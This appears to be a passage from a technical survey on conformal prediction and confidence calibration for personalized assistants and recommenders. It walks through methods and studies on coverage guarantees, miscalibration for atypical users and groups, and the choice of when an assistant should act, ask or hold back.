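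Even with nine valid scores, the threshold is unreliable. It equals the person's highest score, so one careless answer can make all later sets too large. It can also be too low, and about 13% of people would get a threshold with a true coverage below 80% because none of their nine answers happened to be hard to predict.

### The first conformal recommenders

*Inductive Conformal Recommender System* (Kagita, Pujari and colleagues, 2021) calibrates on one user's own history. It splits the items the user has consumed into an earlier and a later part, and uses the later part as the calibration sample. Each item gets a conformity score based on how often other people consumed it after the items in the earlier part. Somebody who has watched *Godfather I*, for instance, is more likely to watch *Godfather II*. The system then pools each candidate with the calibration items, and the candidate's p-value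 is the share of the pool with scores no higher than its own. The system recommends every candidate with a p-value above α.

The paper's worked example has two calibration items, fewer than the minimum of nine, so a p-value can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1. All of these are above 0.1, so a system with a 90% target would recommend the entire catalog.

Kagita and colleagues prove that if the user's next item is exchangeable with the calibration items, the recommended set will omit it with probability at most α. This is narrower than the limit on wrong recommendations they describe, because the set may still contain hundreds of films the user would hate. Their experiments, on seven collections of film ratings, count every rated film as a success, including those with one star. The sets therefore cover what people watch, which is only indirect evidence of what they like. The experiments mainly show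 that the method is much faster than the group's earlier version at similar accuracy.

Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees*, limit the opposite error, the share of bad items in the list. Their method ranks the items and starts with a cutoff so strict that hardly any get through. It then lowers the cutoff in small steps and checks the calibration data after each step. It continues as long as:

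average share of bad items + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) < α

The square root is a safety margin, where n is the number of calibration queries and δ is the accepted risk that the whole calibration fails. With 1,000 queries and a δ of 10%, the margin is 3.4 points, so under a 20% limit, up to about 16.6% of a list's items can be bad in the calibration data. With 20 queries the margin is 24 points, and the method can't approve any list at that limit, even if the calibration data contains no bad items. One user's history is therefore too short for this guarantee as well.

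For a list that the user reads, a guaranteed limit on bad items is probably more useful than guaranteed coverage. Coverage suits a system that must avoid ruling out the right answer too early. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on search results from Yahoo and Microsoft, counting an item as good if it ranked near the top for the query. Those rankings measure relevance to a query, not a particular user's taste.

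### Choosing an action from a set

A set of likely ratings doesn't determine whether a system should recommend the film. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove that if the goal is to avoid bad outcomes and the only guarantee is the sets' average coverage, the best rule is to compare worst cases. The system finds the worst result each action could have across the answers in the set, then takes the action whose worst result is best.

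They applied this to the film ratings in MovieLens. The value of a recommendation is the user's rating minus 3, and holding back is always worth 0:

| Action | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Do not recommend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the earlier example, the set for film 1 is four or five stars, so the worst result of recommending it is +1, and the system recommends it. The set for film 2 goes down to two stars, so the worst result is −1, and the system does not recommend it. A system that maximized expected value would recommend both, because the expected value of film 2 is +0.35 under the model's probabilities.

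The paper's method, Risk Averse Calibration, goes further and designs the sets for the decision. It chooses the coverage for each film separately, rather than applying one probability cutoff to all films, so that the guaranteed results are as good as possible on average while overall coverage stays on target. With a 95% target, it recommended 75% fewer films that users had given one or two stars than a system that maximized the average result, but the average value of its decisions was 15% lower. Avoiding bad films can mean passing over films like Film 2, which had an even chance of four or five stars. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a bad evening is than a missed good one.

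This result is closer to real preferences than the search rankings are, since the outcomes are people's own ratings. But the guarantee is an average over all films, not just the recommended ones. Not recommending a film is worth 0 whatever the rating would have been, so the method can give that film a set with all five ratings without lowering the value of the decision. If half the films are like film 1, whose sets are right 90% of the time, and half are like film 2, whose sets are always right, the system meets a 95% target even though one in ten of the films it recommends gets three stars or fewer. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that an average guarantee may not be enough and leave guarantees for each action to later work.

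The study also treats each user-film pair as one data point and splits these pairs into training, calibration and test data. The same user can appear in all three, so the results apply better to new films for known users than to new users.

### Recommending one item after another

In a feed, each recommendation affects what the user does next, so a threshold set from yesterday's sessions may not fit today's. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (Si and Wei, 2026) adjusts the threshold during use. The system estimates how far each item falls short of the best one, keeps the items whose estimated shortfall is within the threshold, and picks from those. The threshold rises by η(1 − α) when the kept set contains no good item and falls by ηα when it contains one. The step size η determines how quickly the threshold adjusts.

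Applied to the film ratings, with a step size of 0.05 and a 90% target, a miss would raise the threshold by 0.045 and a hit would lower it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel out one miss, which keeps the miss rate near 10% in the long run. The proof doesn't need exchangeability and holds even if tastes change. For scores between 0 and 1 and a starting threshold in the same range, the difference between the actual miss rate and the target after T answers is at most:

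(1 + η) / (η × T)

After 100 answers this allows a difference of 21 percentage points, and after 1,000 answers about two. A bigger step tightens the limit, but makes the sets change size abruptly after every miss. The guarantee also applies only to the average over time, so a system that listed every film nine times out of ten and no films the tenth time would meet a 90% target exactly.

Si and Wei compared two versions of their system with four existing recommenders in 19 simulated settings, based on data from the video app Kuaishou and from MovieLens. In every setting, one of the two versions showed users more distinct items than any competitor, between 1.11 and 5.21 times as many as the best one. Sessions were about as long as with the competitors, and the kept sets were no larger than the competitors' lists.

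The users in these tests were simulated, and after each step the system received feedback on whether its set contained an item close to the best one. A real service rarely has this information. If a user ignores three suggestions, the set may have contained no good items, or it may have contained one that the system didn't show. Even in the simulator, "best" meant the highest chance of an immediate click or like, so the guarantee limits how often the set lacks a near-best item by that measure, not by what the user would value most. Si and Wei make this distinction, and they can extend the guarantee to long-term value only by assuming that the measure is close to it.

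### A set of choices is not a set of preferences

All these methods cover observed behavior, such as a choice or a rating. The preference behind it is harder to cover because nobody observes it. Suppose a traveler takes the morning flight 70% of the time. If the prediction set contains only "morning" and the traveler takes the evening flight today, the set has missed the choice, but the preference for mornings may not have changed. A set containing both flights always covers the choice but doesn't show which flight the traveler prefers or how strongly.

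Zheng, Zhou and Zhu note in *Beyond Prediction* (2026) that different preferences can lead to the same rating. Their method, LatentCP, first builds an ordinary conformal set for the observable answer, then keeps every possible preference that would make an answer inside that set sufficiently likely. This requires a model of how preferences lead to answers, but not a record of anyone's true preferences. Zheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on wildfire risk in California.

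Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, apply the idea to people's choices between chatbot answers. They use the Bradley–Terry model, with a hidden score for each answer. The method has two error rates: α for the preference and a smaller one, γ, for the observed choice. It keeps a possible preference if:

P(choice is in the set, given this preference) ≥ 1 − γ/α

The choice falls outside the conformal set at most a fraction γ of the time, so the true preference gives an average probability of at most γ to choices outside the set. Because this probability can't be negative, it exceeds γ/α in at most a fraction α of cases, by Markov's inequality. The method therefore drops the true preference in at most a fraction α of cases.

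With a 90% target for the preference, the second error rate determines what a set with only answer A reveals:

| γ | Coverage of the observed choice | What the set "A" reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | The user would choose A at least 90% of the time |
| 2% | 98% | The user would choose A at least 80% of the time |
| 5% | 95% | The user would choose A at least half the time |

A strong conclusion about the preference requires a set that covers nearly every choice, and such a set will usually contain both answers. When it does, the method rules out no preference, from a strong liking for A to a strong liking for B. For example, if a traveler takes the favored flight 90% of the time and nothing predicts the exceptions, a set containing only that flight can't cover 98% of their choices. This caution is justified, but the method may be of little use for people whose choices vary.

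The guarantee also depends on the preference model being right. If the real choice probabilities differ from the model's by an average of Δ, the error limit rises from α to α(1 + Δ/γ). With an α of 10% and a γ of 2%, an average difference of two percentage points doubles the limit to 20%. Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't depend on a correct preference model, because its guarantee covers only observable outcomes.

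The hidden scores in *LatentCP-DPO* depend on the question and the answers but not on the user, so the method, like an ordinary reward model, misses disagreements between users. A developer could add the user's history to the question, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

Liu and colleagues use the sets to train a language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from choices between answers without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO can produce an overconfident model when the choices are few or noisy. Their version trains against the least favorable preference that the set allows. With an α of 10% and a γ of 2%, the target probability of A is 80% when the set contains only A, and 50% when it contains both answers. This protects against overconfidence but makes the model underconfident about users who would choose A 99% of the time. They prove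 that such a bias can remain no matter how many questions they add to the training, as long as the calibration sample and the error rates stay the same.

The main experiment used Nectar, a collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4, not people, ranked from best to worst. Six answers can be ranked in 720 ways, and the prediction sets contained the rankings that were plausible according to the trained model. At the same target coverage, the new method's sets were 2.8% smaller on average than those of ordinary DPO, and its accuracy on pairs of answers was almost the same (66.6% compared with 66.5%). Nectar has no record of the hidden scores, so the experiment could measure how often the sets contained the recorded ranking but not how often the method covered those scores.

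## Checking confidence for users who differ from the majority

The business travelers and families described earlier showed that errors about two groups can cancel out in the average. If one group is small, its error can be very large. Suppose an assistant attaches 80% confidence to every guess, and one user in ten has tastes that it mostly gets wrong:

| Users | Share of users | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
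|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 90% | 80% | 85% | −5 points |
| Atypical | 10% | 80% | 35% | +45 points |
| All | 100% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The errors cancel out exactly:

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80

The pooled ECE is zero, and a larger sample would confirm it. But if the assistant is guessing which of three flights each traveler will take, its guesses for atypical users are barely better than chance. Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, then averaging the gaps weighted by group size, gives 0.09. The two groups contribute equally to that figure, although one is nine times larger than the other.

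*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, gives a more extreme example. Two groups hold opposite views, and a model assigns each group the other's views. The model matches the overall 50–50 split, but it predicts 20% support in a group where actual support is 80%.

Errors also cancel out in real systems. *Zuse* (2026), which presents a decision model for European languages, reports a calibration error of 0.035 when computed separately for each source of test questions, more than twice the pooled figure. The model was overconfident on some sources and underconfident on others. These sources represent different tasks rather than different users. Across languages, the gap between confidence and accuracy varied only about as much as sampling noise would produce. An auditor can therefore split the data and still miss the problem by choosing the wrong groups.

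### Why models fall back on the average person

If nothing in the data separates typical users from atypical ones, 80% is the best number the assistant in the example can give. Log loss and the Brier score both reward a model for reporting the share of similar-looking users who would make a given choice, so training pushes the model towards the average person whenever it can't tell people apart.

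Some developers make this worse by discarding minority answers before training. If 70% of raters prefer a formal reply and the training data keep only the majority's answer, the model learns to predict that everyone prefers it. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, trained models on such filtered data and plotted how often each predicted outcome occurred against its predicted probability. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. In the five tests on moral judgments and safety ratings, the average slope was between 0.42 and 0.74. In a sixth test, on people's choices between chatbot answers, the slope was 1.13, so the model was slightly underconfident on average.

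Language models can also guess what an average user would say when they lack information about the real one. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine models could guess 9,400 answers about sharing data with AI systems, which 1,000 real people had given in five earlier studies. The questions, such as how often someone shares personal identifiers with a chatbot, covered privacy attitudes and reported behavior, which are related to preferences but not the same. A guess counted as right if it matched the answer on a four- or five-point scale, or came within 15 points of it on a scale of 0 to 100.

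Without a persona, the models usually reasoned about what an average user would do. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result with a persona, 40.4%, using people's experience with AI and their stated privacy attitudes. The next table averages results from four models and groups users by these two characteristics.

| Privacy concern | Experience with AI | Users | Accuracy without persona | Accuracy with persona |
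|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 161 | 33.9% | 37.3% |
| High | Medium | 226 | 33.9% | 42.4% |
| Medium | Medium | 187 | 39.9% | 41.5% |
| Low | High | 221 | 35.4% | 36.5% |
| Low | Low | 205 | 36.0% | 39.3% |

Without a persona, accuracy was highest for people in the middle on both characteristics, as one would expect from a model that bases its predictions on an average user. Personas helped most with people who worried about privacy but had only medium experience with AI, and hardly helped with experienced users who had few worries. The difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest groups stayed at about six points.

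The two groups with the most AI experience were the hardest to predict once the models had a persona. Flemings and Annavaram suggest that the models infer willingness to share data from experience with AI, when these users may be more careful with their data. They didn't test this explanation. These users made up 38% of the sample, so a group can be hard to predict even when it isn't small.

A personalized system can have high average accuracy and still serve an individual user badly. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models on eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A single reward model for everybody failed to capture that user's preferences, while a model trained only on the user's own choices succeeded. A method that combined individual and shared preferences had the best average accuracy but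 only partly captured this user's preferences.

Neither study compared the models' confidence with their accuracy, so neither shows overconfidence. A model that is right 37% of the time about experienced AI users would be overconfident only if it reported confidence above 37%, such as the 42% that would be accurate for an easier group. The recommender audit described earlier comes closer to showing overconfidence, because Mistral's hit rate fell for users with obscure tastes while its confidence hardly fell, but the hits in that audit did not measure taste.

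### Three meanings of "atypical"

"Atypical" can mean several things, and a user may be atypical in one sense but not in another.

| Meaning | Example | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a small group | One of the few travelers who bring a guide dog | The group's share of the data and its number of people |
| Unusual within a group | A yoga teacher who prefers steakhouses | How often the group's most common answer matches this person's |
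| Far from the training data | A traveler whose requests resemble none in the training data | Distance to the nearest training examples, or how probable the description is under a model of the data |

Group size is the easiest of these to measure, but it doesn't show whether members agree. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) compared the size of demographic groups with how far each group's most popular answer led its second. Across 22,837 combinations of question and group, the correlation was −0.007. Small groups were about as united as large ones, and a member of a very small group can still be typical of it.

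An auditor can find people who are unusual within a group by adapting a measure that Dong and colleagues used in 2025. They predicted each user's choices from the majority vote and called someone a minority user if fewer than half of those predictions were right. In real data on summaries of Reddit posts, the vote matched the choices of the five most active annotators 81% to 87% of the time, so none of the five was a minority user. The auditor would take the vote within the user's own group instead of across everyone. Counter-stereotypical users, about whom the models in MirageBench made fewer unsupported claims, may also be atypical by this measure.

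Labelling a user as differing from the majority is unreliable when the label is based on only a few answers. Someone who agrees with the majority 65% of the time has about a 9% chance of agreeing on fewer than five of ten questions. The auditor also needs to label users with one set of answers and test calibration with another. Otherwise, the audit selects people because the majority's answer was wrong for them, then counts the same mismatches against an assistant that usually predicts that answer.

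Distance from the training data requires a model of what those data look like. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the atypicality of an input x as:

a(x) = −max over answers y of log P(x | y)

An input is atypical if it would be improbable whichever answer were correct. Researchers estimate this by fitting bell curves to a neural network's internal representations of the training examples, or by measuring the input's distance to the nearest examples. For a language model, they use the negative log probability of the prompt. This measure grows with the length of the text, so an auditor comparing personas should divide it by the number of tokens. Otherwise, a user with a long history will look unusual merely because their prompt is longer.

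### More overconfident about unusual cases

*Beyond Confidence* introduced this use of atypicality as a check on confidence. Its tests covered image classifiers and language models on tasks such as sorting news articles, not user preferences. Yuksekgonul and colleagues grouped the test cases by atypicality and found that accuracy fell and expected calibration error (ECE) rose as cases became less typical. Among image predictions in the same confidence range, those for atypical images were wrong more often, which is evidence of overconfidence and not just of harder cases.

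A similar result has been proved for logistic regression with two possible answers and normally distributed features. If the true effects are small enough and the sample is large compared with the number of features, average overconfidence rises with atypicality. Overconfidence is also worse in smaller samples. Intuitively, every fitted coefficient contains some error, and extreme features multiply that error. A traveler with an unusual combination of habits could get an extreme probability for the same reason, though nobody has tested this on an assistant.

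A single temperature can't fix such a pattern, because unusual cases need a larger correction than ordinary ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore let the correction depend on atypicality:

log(new probability of y) = φ(a) × log(old probability of y) + S_y + constant

The multiplier φ acts as an inverse temperature, and S_y adjusts for answers that are rare in the training data. Suppose an assistant is 90% confident that a user prefers one of two flights, and S_y is the same for both. A multiplier of 1 for a typical user leaves it at 90%, while a multiplier of 0.5 for an atypical user lowers it to 75%. Only three numbers determine φ, so the method needs much less calibration data than a separate correction for every small group.

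In a test on photographs of skin conditions, the method also reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) for every skin tone without using skin tone as an input. Its ECE was 0.072 for the skin tone with the most error, close to the 0.062 that ordinary temperature scaling and a separate temperature for each skin tone both achieved for the skin tone with the least.

The choice of language may have a similar effect on an assistant's confidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to factual questions were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. This difference involves confidence as well as accuracy, because the Mandarin answers were still strongly worded despite being less reliable. *Zuse* found almost no such difference, but it measured numerical confidence in another model, so the results don't contradict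 each other.

### Twelve groups in a Pew survey

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (Rafe and Das, May 2026) tested both overconfidence and prediction sets on real people's answers to an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of US adults. Rafe and Das predicted whether 4,591 respondents expected the effect of AI to be very positive, somewhat positive, neutral, somewhat negative or very negative. They excluded 757 people who answered "not sure".

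The predictors were statistical models estimating people's attitudes, not chat assistants estimating their preferences. The strongest model, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. It was right 52% of the time, using 66 facts about each respondent, including 27 answers about concern and excitement over AI.

The study grouped respondents by four categories of race and ethnicity and three levels of education, making 12 groups. It randomly divided the respondents 100 times into about 40% for training, 30% for calibration and 30% for testing. The calibration part contained 355 White respondents with at most a high school education, but only 32 college graduates in the "Asian or other" category.

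Rafe and Das used one conformal threshold for everybody with a 90% target, and average coverage was 90.5%. The sets were large, averaging 3.24 of the five answers. The coverage gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups in each split averaged 13.5 percentage points.

Much of that gap is probably noise. Coverage in a test group of 32 people has a standard error of about five points even if its true coverage is 90%, and comparing the highest and lowest of 12 such figures makes the noise look like inequality. By a rough calculation, 12 groups of these sizes would show an average gap of about 12 points even if they all had the same true coverage. The study's gap was 11.5 points before the survey responses were weighted to resemble the US population and 13.5 points after.

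Averaging each group's coverage over all 100 splits removes much of this noise. The averages ranged from 86.7% for Black college graduates to 92.3% for people in the "Asian or other" category with some college education, a difference of 5.6 points. This difference is still uncertain because the splits reuse the same respondents. The sample included only 151 Black college graduates, so the margin of error on their coverage could be as large as five points. The study shows that average coverage doesn't guarantee that every group is well served, but its results aren't precise enough to identify which groups are not.

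XGBoost was overconfident about all 12 groups, by 1.7 to 11.6 percentage points. Its average confidence ranged only from 56% to 58% across the groups, while its accuracy ranged from 44% to 55%. It was most overconfident about Hispanic college graduates, with 55.9% confidence and 44.3% accuracy. With 209 people in that group, the margin of error is about seven points before weighting, so the gap is unlikely to be chance, but the ranking of the groups is much less certain.

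### A separate threshold for each group

Mondrian conformal prediction addresses unequal coverage by calibrating each group on its own members. A system puts each calibration case into one category, finds a threshold for each category in the usual way, and then applies the threshold for a new person's category.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the example of a system with an advertised 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. In theory, using a separate threshold for each category of people fixes this. If the cases are exchangeable, the chance of missing a person's real answer, given their category, is no higher than the chosen error rate. But thresholds are unreliable when they are based on small groups.

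In the Pew study, the threshold for Black college graduates was the 42nd smallest of about 45 scores, so a few unusual respondents could change it a lot. The true coverage of a threshold typically differs from its average by about four points when it is set from 45 scores, but by less than one point when it is set from all 1,383 calibration cases. Separate thresholds therefore replaced a shared error with a different random error for each group, and the average gap widened from 13.5 to 14.7 points.

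Rafe and Das also tried a compromise that pulls each group's threshold towards the common one:

new threshold = w × group threshold + (1 − w) × common threshold, with w = n / (n + 50)

Here n is the number of calibration cases in the group. The group's own threshold gets a weight of 0.47 with 45 cases and 0.88 with 355. This is the same idea as the partial pooling of users' accuracy described earlier. The last row of the table gives the range of the groups' averages over all splits.

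| | Common threshold | Separate thresholds | Shrunk thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall coverage | 90.5% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Average answers per set | 3.24 | 3.28 | 3.25 |
| Average gap within a split | 13.5 points | 14.7 points | 13.3 points |
| Lowest and highest group average | 86.7% and 92.3% | 89.7% and 93.5% | 89.5% and 92.9% |

Shrinking reduced the gap to 13.3 points, which is not measurably different from the result with a common threshold. It also added fewer answers to the sets: at most 0.16 for any group, whereas separate thresholds added an average of 0.44 for Black college graduates. However, the formal guarantee no longer holds, because the proof requires a threshold taken directly from the ranked scores.

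The last row of the table is more favorable to separate thresholds for XGBoost than Rafe and Das's description of them as a failure. Every group's average coverage came within half a point of the target or exceeded it, and the range of averages narrowed from 5.6 to 3.8 points. Shrinking narrowed it further, to 3.4. On average, separate thresholds roughly matched the theory, but they made the result of any single calibration less predictable, which matters to a company that calibrates its assistant once and then uses the thresholds for months.

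More data for the small groups would reduce the noise. Merging groups also helps, but it can hide differences within the merged groups. When the study divided people only by education, the gap with a common threshold was 2.7 points, though race may still have mattered. Using the survey weights to set the thresholds gave a worse result, a gap of 17.7 points.

### No useful guarantee for every individual

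Smaller and smaller groups lead eventually to a group of one. Vovk proves that no method can give every individual a useful coverage guarantee without assumptions about how people's answers relate to their descriptions. The result applies to descriptions so specific that the chance of seeing exactly the same one again is zero. For a question with a fixed list of answers, any method that guarantees coverage of 1 − α for almost every such description must satisfy:

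P(the set contains answer y) ≥ 1 − α, for every possible answer y

With five possible film ratings and a 90% target, each rating must appear in the prediction set at least 90% of the time. The average set then contains at least 4.5 of the five ratings, however good the model is.

A finite sample can't rule out an exception for a user with one exact description. Thousands of similar people may have given a film five stars, but this person could still give it one. A method guaranteed to have 90% coverage in every possible world must therefore allow for a one-star rating and, by the same argument, every other rating. This limit doesn't apply to situations that recur. If a traveler faces the same choice many times, the system can calibrate its confidence on those occasions alone.

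One compromise is to protect every group above a certain size. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) study this approach for numerical answers, such as a change in blood pressure, in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. They require coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, including groups that nobody has defined.

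There is an easy way to meet this requirement. With a 90% target and groups of at least 10%, the system can aim for 99% coverage overall. Misses then affect at most 1% of all people, so even if they all fall in one group that makes up a tenth of the population, that group still has 90% coverage:

1 − α × δ = 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%

The prediction ranges become very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can make them much narrower if it must protect all possible groups. But their method can give useful guarantees for a limited collection of groups chosen in advance. It finds a threshold for each sufficiently large group a person belongs to and uses the most cautious one. If a retired traveler with a guide dog belongs to groups with thresholds of 0.82 and 0.90, the system uses 0.90.

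Later work weakens the requirement in other ways. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a condition that weights coverage errors by a function h of the user's description and requires the weighted average to be zero:

average of h(description) × (covered − 0.9) = 0

"Covered" is 1 if the set contains the answer and 0 otherwise. If h is 1 for retired travelers and 0 for everyone else, the condition requires 90% coverage for retired travelers. Other functions can give some people more weight than others without dividing them into distinct groups. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites a method that instead assumes the scores come from a mixture of distributions. For an assistant, the guarantee would then depend on users falling into a few types.

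### Calibration across many groups

Multicalibration, or calibration within overlapping groups, is a similar compromise for probabilities. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea and proved that it is possible for any collection of large groups. The resulting predictor is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

A simple version repeatedly looks for a group and a confidence level at which accuracy clearly differs from confidence, then sets the confidence of those predictions to the observed accuracy. In the example with 80% confidence for everybody, it would lower the confidence for atypical users to 35% and raise it for the others to 85%, which reduces the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.138. Each useful correction lowers the score, so the process eventually stops, but on a small sample it can start correcting noise. Tax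 and colleagues name this risk of overfitting as one reason companies have been slow to adopt multicalibration. Another is that earlier methods required developers to define every group, such as "adults in the US", by hand.

The most relevant test on preferences used about 169,000 human choices between chatbot answers. Parappan and Henao grouped the choices by the values they reflected and gave each group its own temperature. This mostly improved calibration. The average calibration slope was 1.00, compared with 1.13 for the model trained on majority answers, and the slope's standard deviation across groups fell from 0.15 to 0.06. Accuracy rose from 61% to 64%.

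That test grouped judgments rather than people, so one person's choices could fall into several groups. The model also received the value label for each choice at test time. A travel assistant may not know whether a traveler's next booking will reflect comfort or thrift, so it may not get the same improvement. In another test, on moral judgments, confidence was well calibrated for values that appeared often in the data but not for those that rarely appeared.

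A person's past choices may show that they differ from the majority even when no recorded feature does. Suppose 10% of users are atypical and make the majority's choice 35% of the time, everyone else makes it 85% of the time, and the assistant always predicts it. An auditor could flag everyone who made the majority's choice at most two times in their first five choices. If the choices are independent, this rule flags 76% of the atypical users and only 3% of the others. The assistant's later predictions would be right about 47% of the time for flagged users and 84% for the rest.

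Those two figures could replace the uniform 80% without anyone needing to know why the flagged users are different. Real users won't fall into two such neat types, so the auditor would have to estimate the figures from later choices by many users. An assistant that holds back more often for flagged users could also treat them unequally, even if its confidence about them is accurate. But while five choices are far too few to calibrate an assistant for one person, they may be enough to show that the average user's preferences predict that person's poorly.

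## Deciding when to act, ask or hold back

When a traveler seems atypical, an assistant can act on its best guess about the next booking, ask the traveler, or hold back and book nothing. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how bad a mistake would be, and how much a question would inconvenience the traveler.

### The threshold for acting without asking

Suppose a right action gains the user b and a wrong one costs c. A question costs k in time and annoyance, but it always reveals the answer, so the assistant then acts correctly. If the guess is right with probability p, the average results are:

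Act: p × b − (1 − p) × c

Ask: b − k

Acting is better than asking when:

p > 1 − k / (b + c)

With b = 1, c = 4 and k = 0.5, the threshold is 0.90. A wrong booking is 5 units worse than a right one, and each question loses 0.5 units, so a wrong booking is as bad as ten questions. The assistant should therefore skip the question only if fewer than one guess in ten is wrong.

Holding back brings no gain or loss. Acting is better than holding back when p is above c / (b + c), which is 0.80 here. This lower threshold applies only when the assistant can't ask, or when the loss from asking is greater than the gain from a right action.

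Now suppose the assistant reports 92% confidence but is right only 75% of the time.

| | Average result if 92% were correct | Real average result at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| Ask | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

The assistant books without asking because its 92% confidence is above the threshold. If that confidence were accurate, booking would be better than asking by 0.10 per booking. But 25 of every 100 flights it books are wrong, instead of the expected eight, so booking is actually worse than asking by 0.75, and worse than booking nothing.

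The loss from acting when the assistant should have asked is (b + c) times the distance between the threshold and the true accuracy, which here is 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 per booking. An assistant that reported 92% confidence and was right 88% of the time would lose only 0.10 per booking. One that reported 99% and was right 92% of the time would lose nothing, because acting was still the best choice. The same calibration error can be harmless or harmful, depending on which side of the threshold the true accuracy falls.

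The formula assumes that the assistant aims for the best average result. A more cautious assistant could compare the worst outcomes in a prediction set, as in the film example.

### What a question is worth

The problem of choosing between acting and asking predates language models. Horvitz discussed it in the late 1990s in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, using the example of LookOut, a Microsoft system for scheduling meetings. More recent work relaxes the assumptions behind the simple threshold.

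One assumption behind the 90% threshold is that mistakes are final. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that it may be best to act at once if the user can easily correct the result. If a traveler could swap a wrong flight for the right one and end up only 1 unit worse off than with a correct booking, the threshold would fall to 50%. But this depends on travelers noticing the mistake. If they caught only half of the wrong bookings, a wrong booking would leave them 3 units worse off on average, and the threshold would be 83%.

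Another assumption is that the user's answer is always right. *CAPTURE* (2026), which concerns agents that must tell a changed preference from a corrupted memory, allows for some wrong answers. If 5% of answers are wrong and the assistant follows them all, asking is worth less and the threshold drops from 90% to 85%. *CAPTURE* stresses that its theorem is not evidence about how accurate real answers are.

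The answer to one question can also improve several guesses. In the model used by *When to Ask a Question* (2026), asking a question loses as much as correctly identifying one preference gains, and a wrong guess only misses that gain. Asking can therefore produce a net gain only if the answer improves more than one guess. If a traveler mentions a baby, for instance, an assistant can better guess which seats, layovers and departure times they prefer.

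In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023), GPT-4 proposed eight yes-or-no questions, and the method picked the one expected to reduce uncertainty most. In 150 shopping tasks with ten products each, this method did better after three questions than two simpler methods did after four. GPT-4 also played the shoppers, so the result may not carry over to real people. The question that reduces uncertainty most also isn't always the most valuable. If the same flight is best for a traveler whatever meal they like, asking about meals takes time without changing the choice. *Rational Clarification* therefore chooses questions by how much they improve the decision, minus a penalty for asking.

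### A survey system with a 75% threshold

The digital twins in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* are a rare example of a system using a confidence threshold to decide whether to answer for real people. GPT-4o received each worker's answers to 25 demographic questions and three short surveys, then predicted the worker's answers to 43 new questions on subjects such as crime, health care and immigration. These questions measured attitudes more than preferences. The system filled in the answer when the token probability of the predicted number was above 75%, and otherwise left the question to the worker.

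The 88 workers also answered the filled-in questions themselves before they saw the twin's answer, so the study could check every prediction.

| | Share of questions | Average confidence | Average error on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered by the twin | 51.1% | 88.8% | 0.97 |
| Left to the worker | 48.9% | 51.0% | 1.47 |

The twin's confidence was clearly somewhat informative, since its errors were a third smaller on the questions it answered. But the result doesn't show that 75% was the right threshold. The study chose it by trial, as a rough compromise between accuracy and answering enough questions to be useful. Under the formula above, 75% is right if giving a wrong answer instead of a right one does exactly four times as much harm as asking. The study measured neither harm, and both probably differ between a worker tired of repetitive questions and a researcher who needs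 valid data.

The average error is also a poor guide to the accuracy of guesses close to the threshold. Answers at 99% confidence could be very accurate while those at 76% are inaccurate, in which case the threshold should be higher. A reliability diagram would show whether this is happening.

The twins were probably overconfident as well. No answer can be off by more than six points, so an average error of 0.97 means that at most 84% of the answers were exactly right, about five percentage points below the average confidence. The real gap is probably much larger, because an answer is off by six points only when the predicted and actual responses are at opposite ends of the scale. If wrong answers were off by two points on average, only about half the answers were exactly right. A one-point error may not matter much in a survey, but then the system needs to estimate its chance of being within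 one point, which the token probability doesn't measure.

About 61% of workers said that the twins' recommendations often matched their choices, but only 5.7% fully trusted the system.

### Whether models act on their own confidence

The survey system applied its threshold in software outside the model. A chat assistant often has to decide for itself whether to answer, and two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether language models use their confidence to make that decision.

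Wang, Zhou and colleagues built a test called RiskEval in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026). A model gains one point for a right answer, gets nothing for abstaining and loses λ points for a wrong answer. It should answer only if its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), the threshold for acting instead of holding back when b = 1 and c = λ. A model that is 90% confident should therefore answer when the penalty is 5 points, because the threshold is 83%, and abstain when the penalty is 10 points, because the threshold is 91%.

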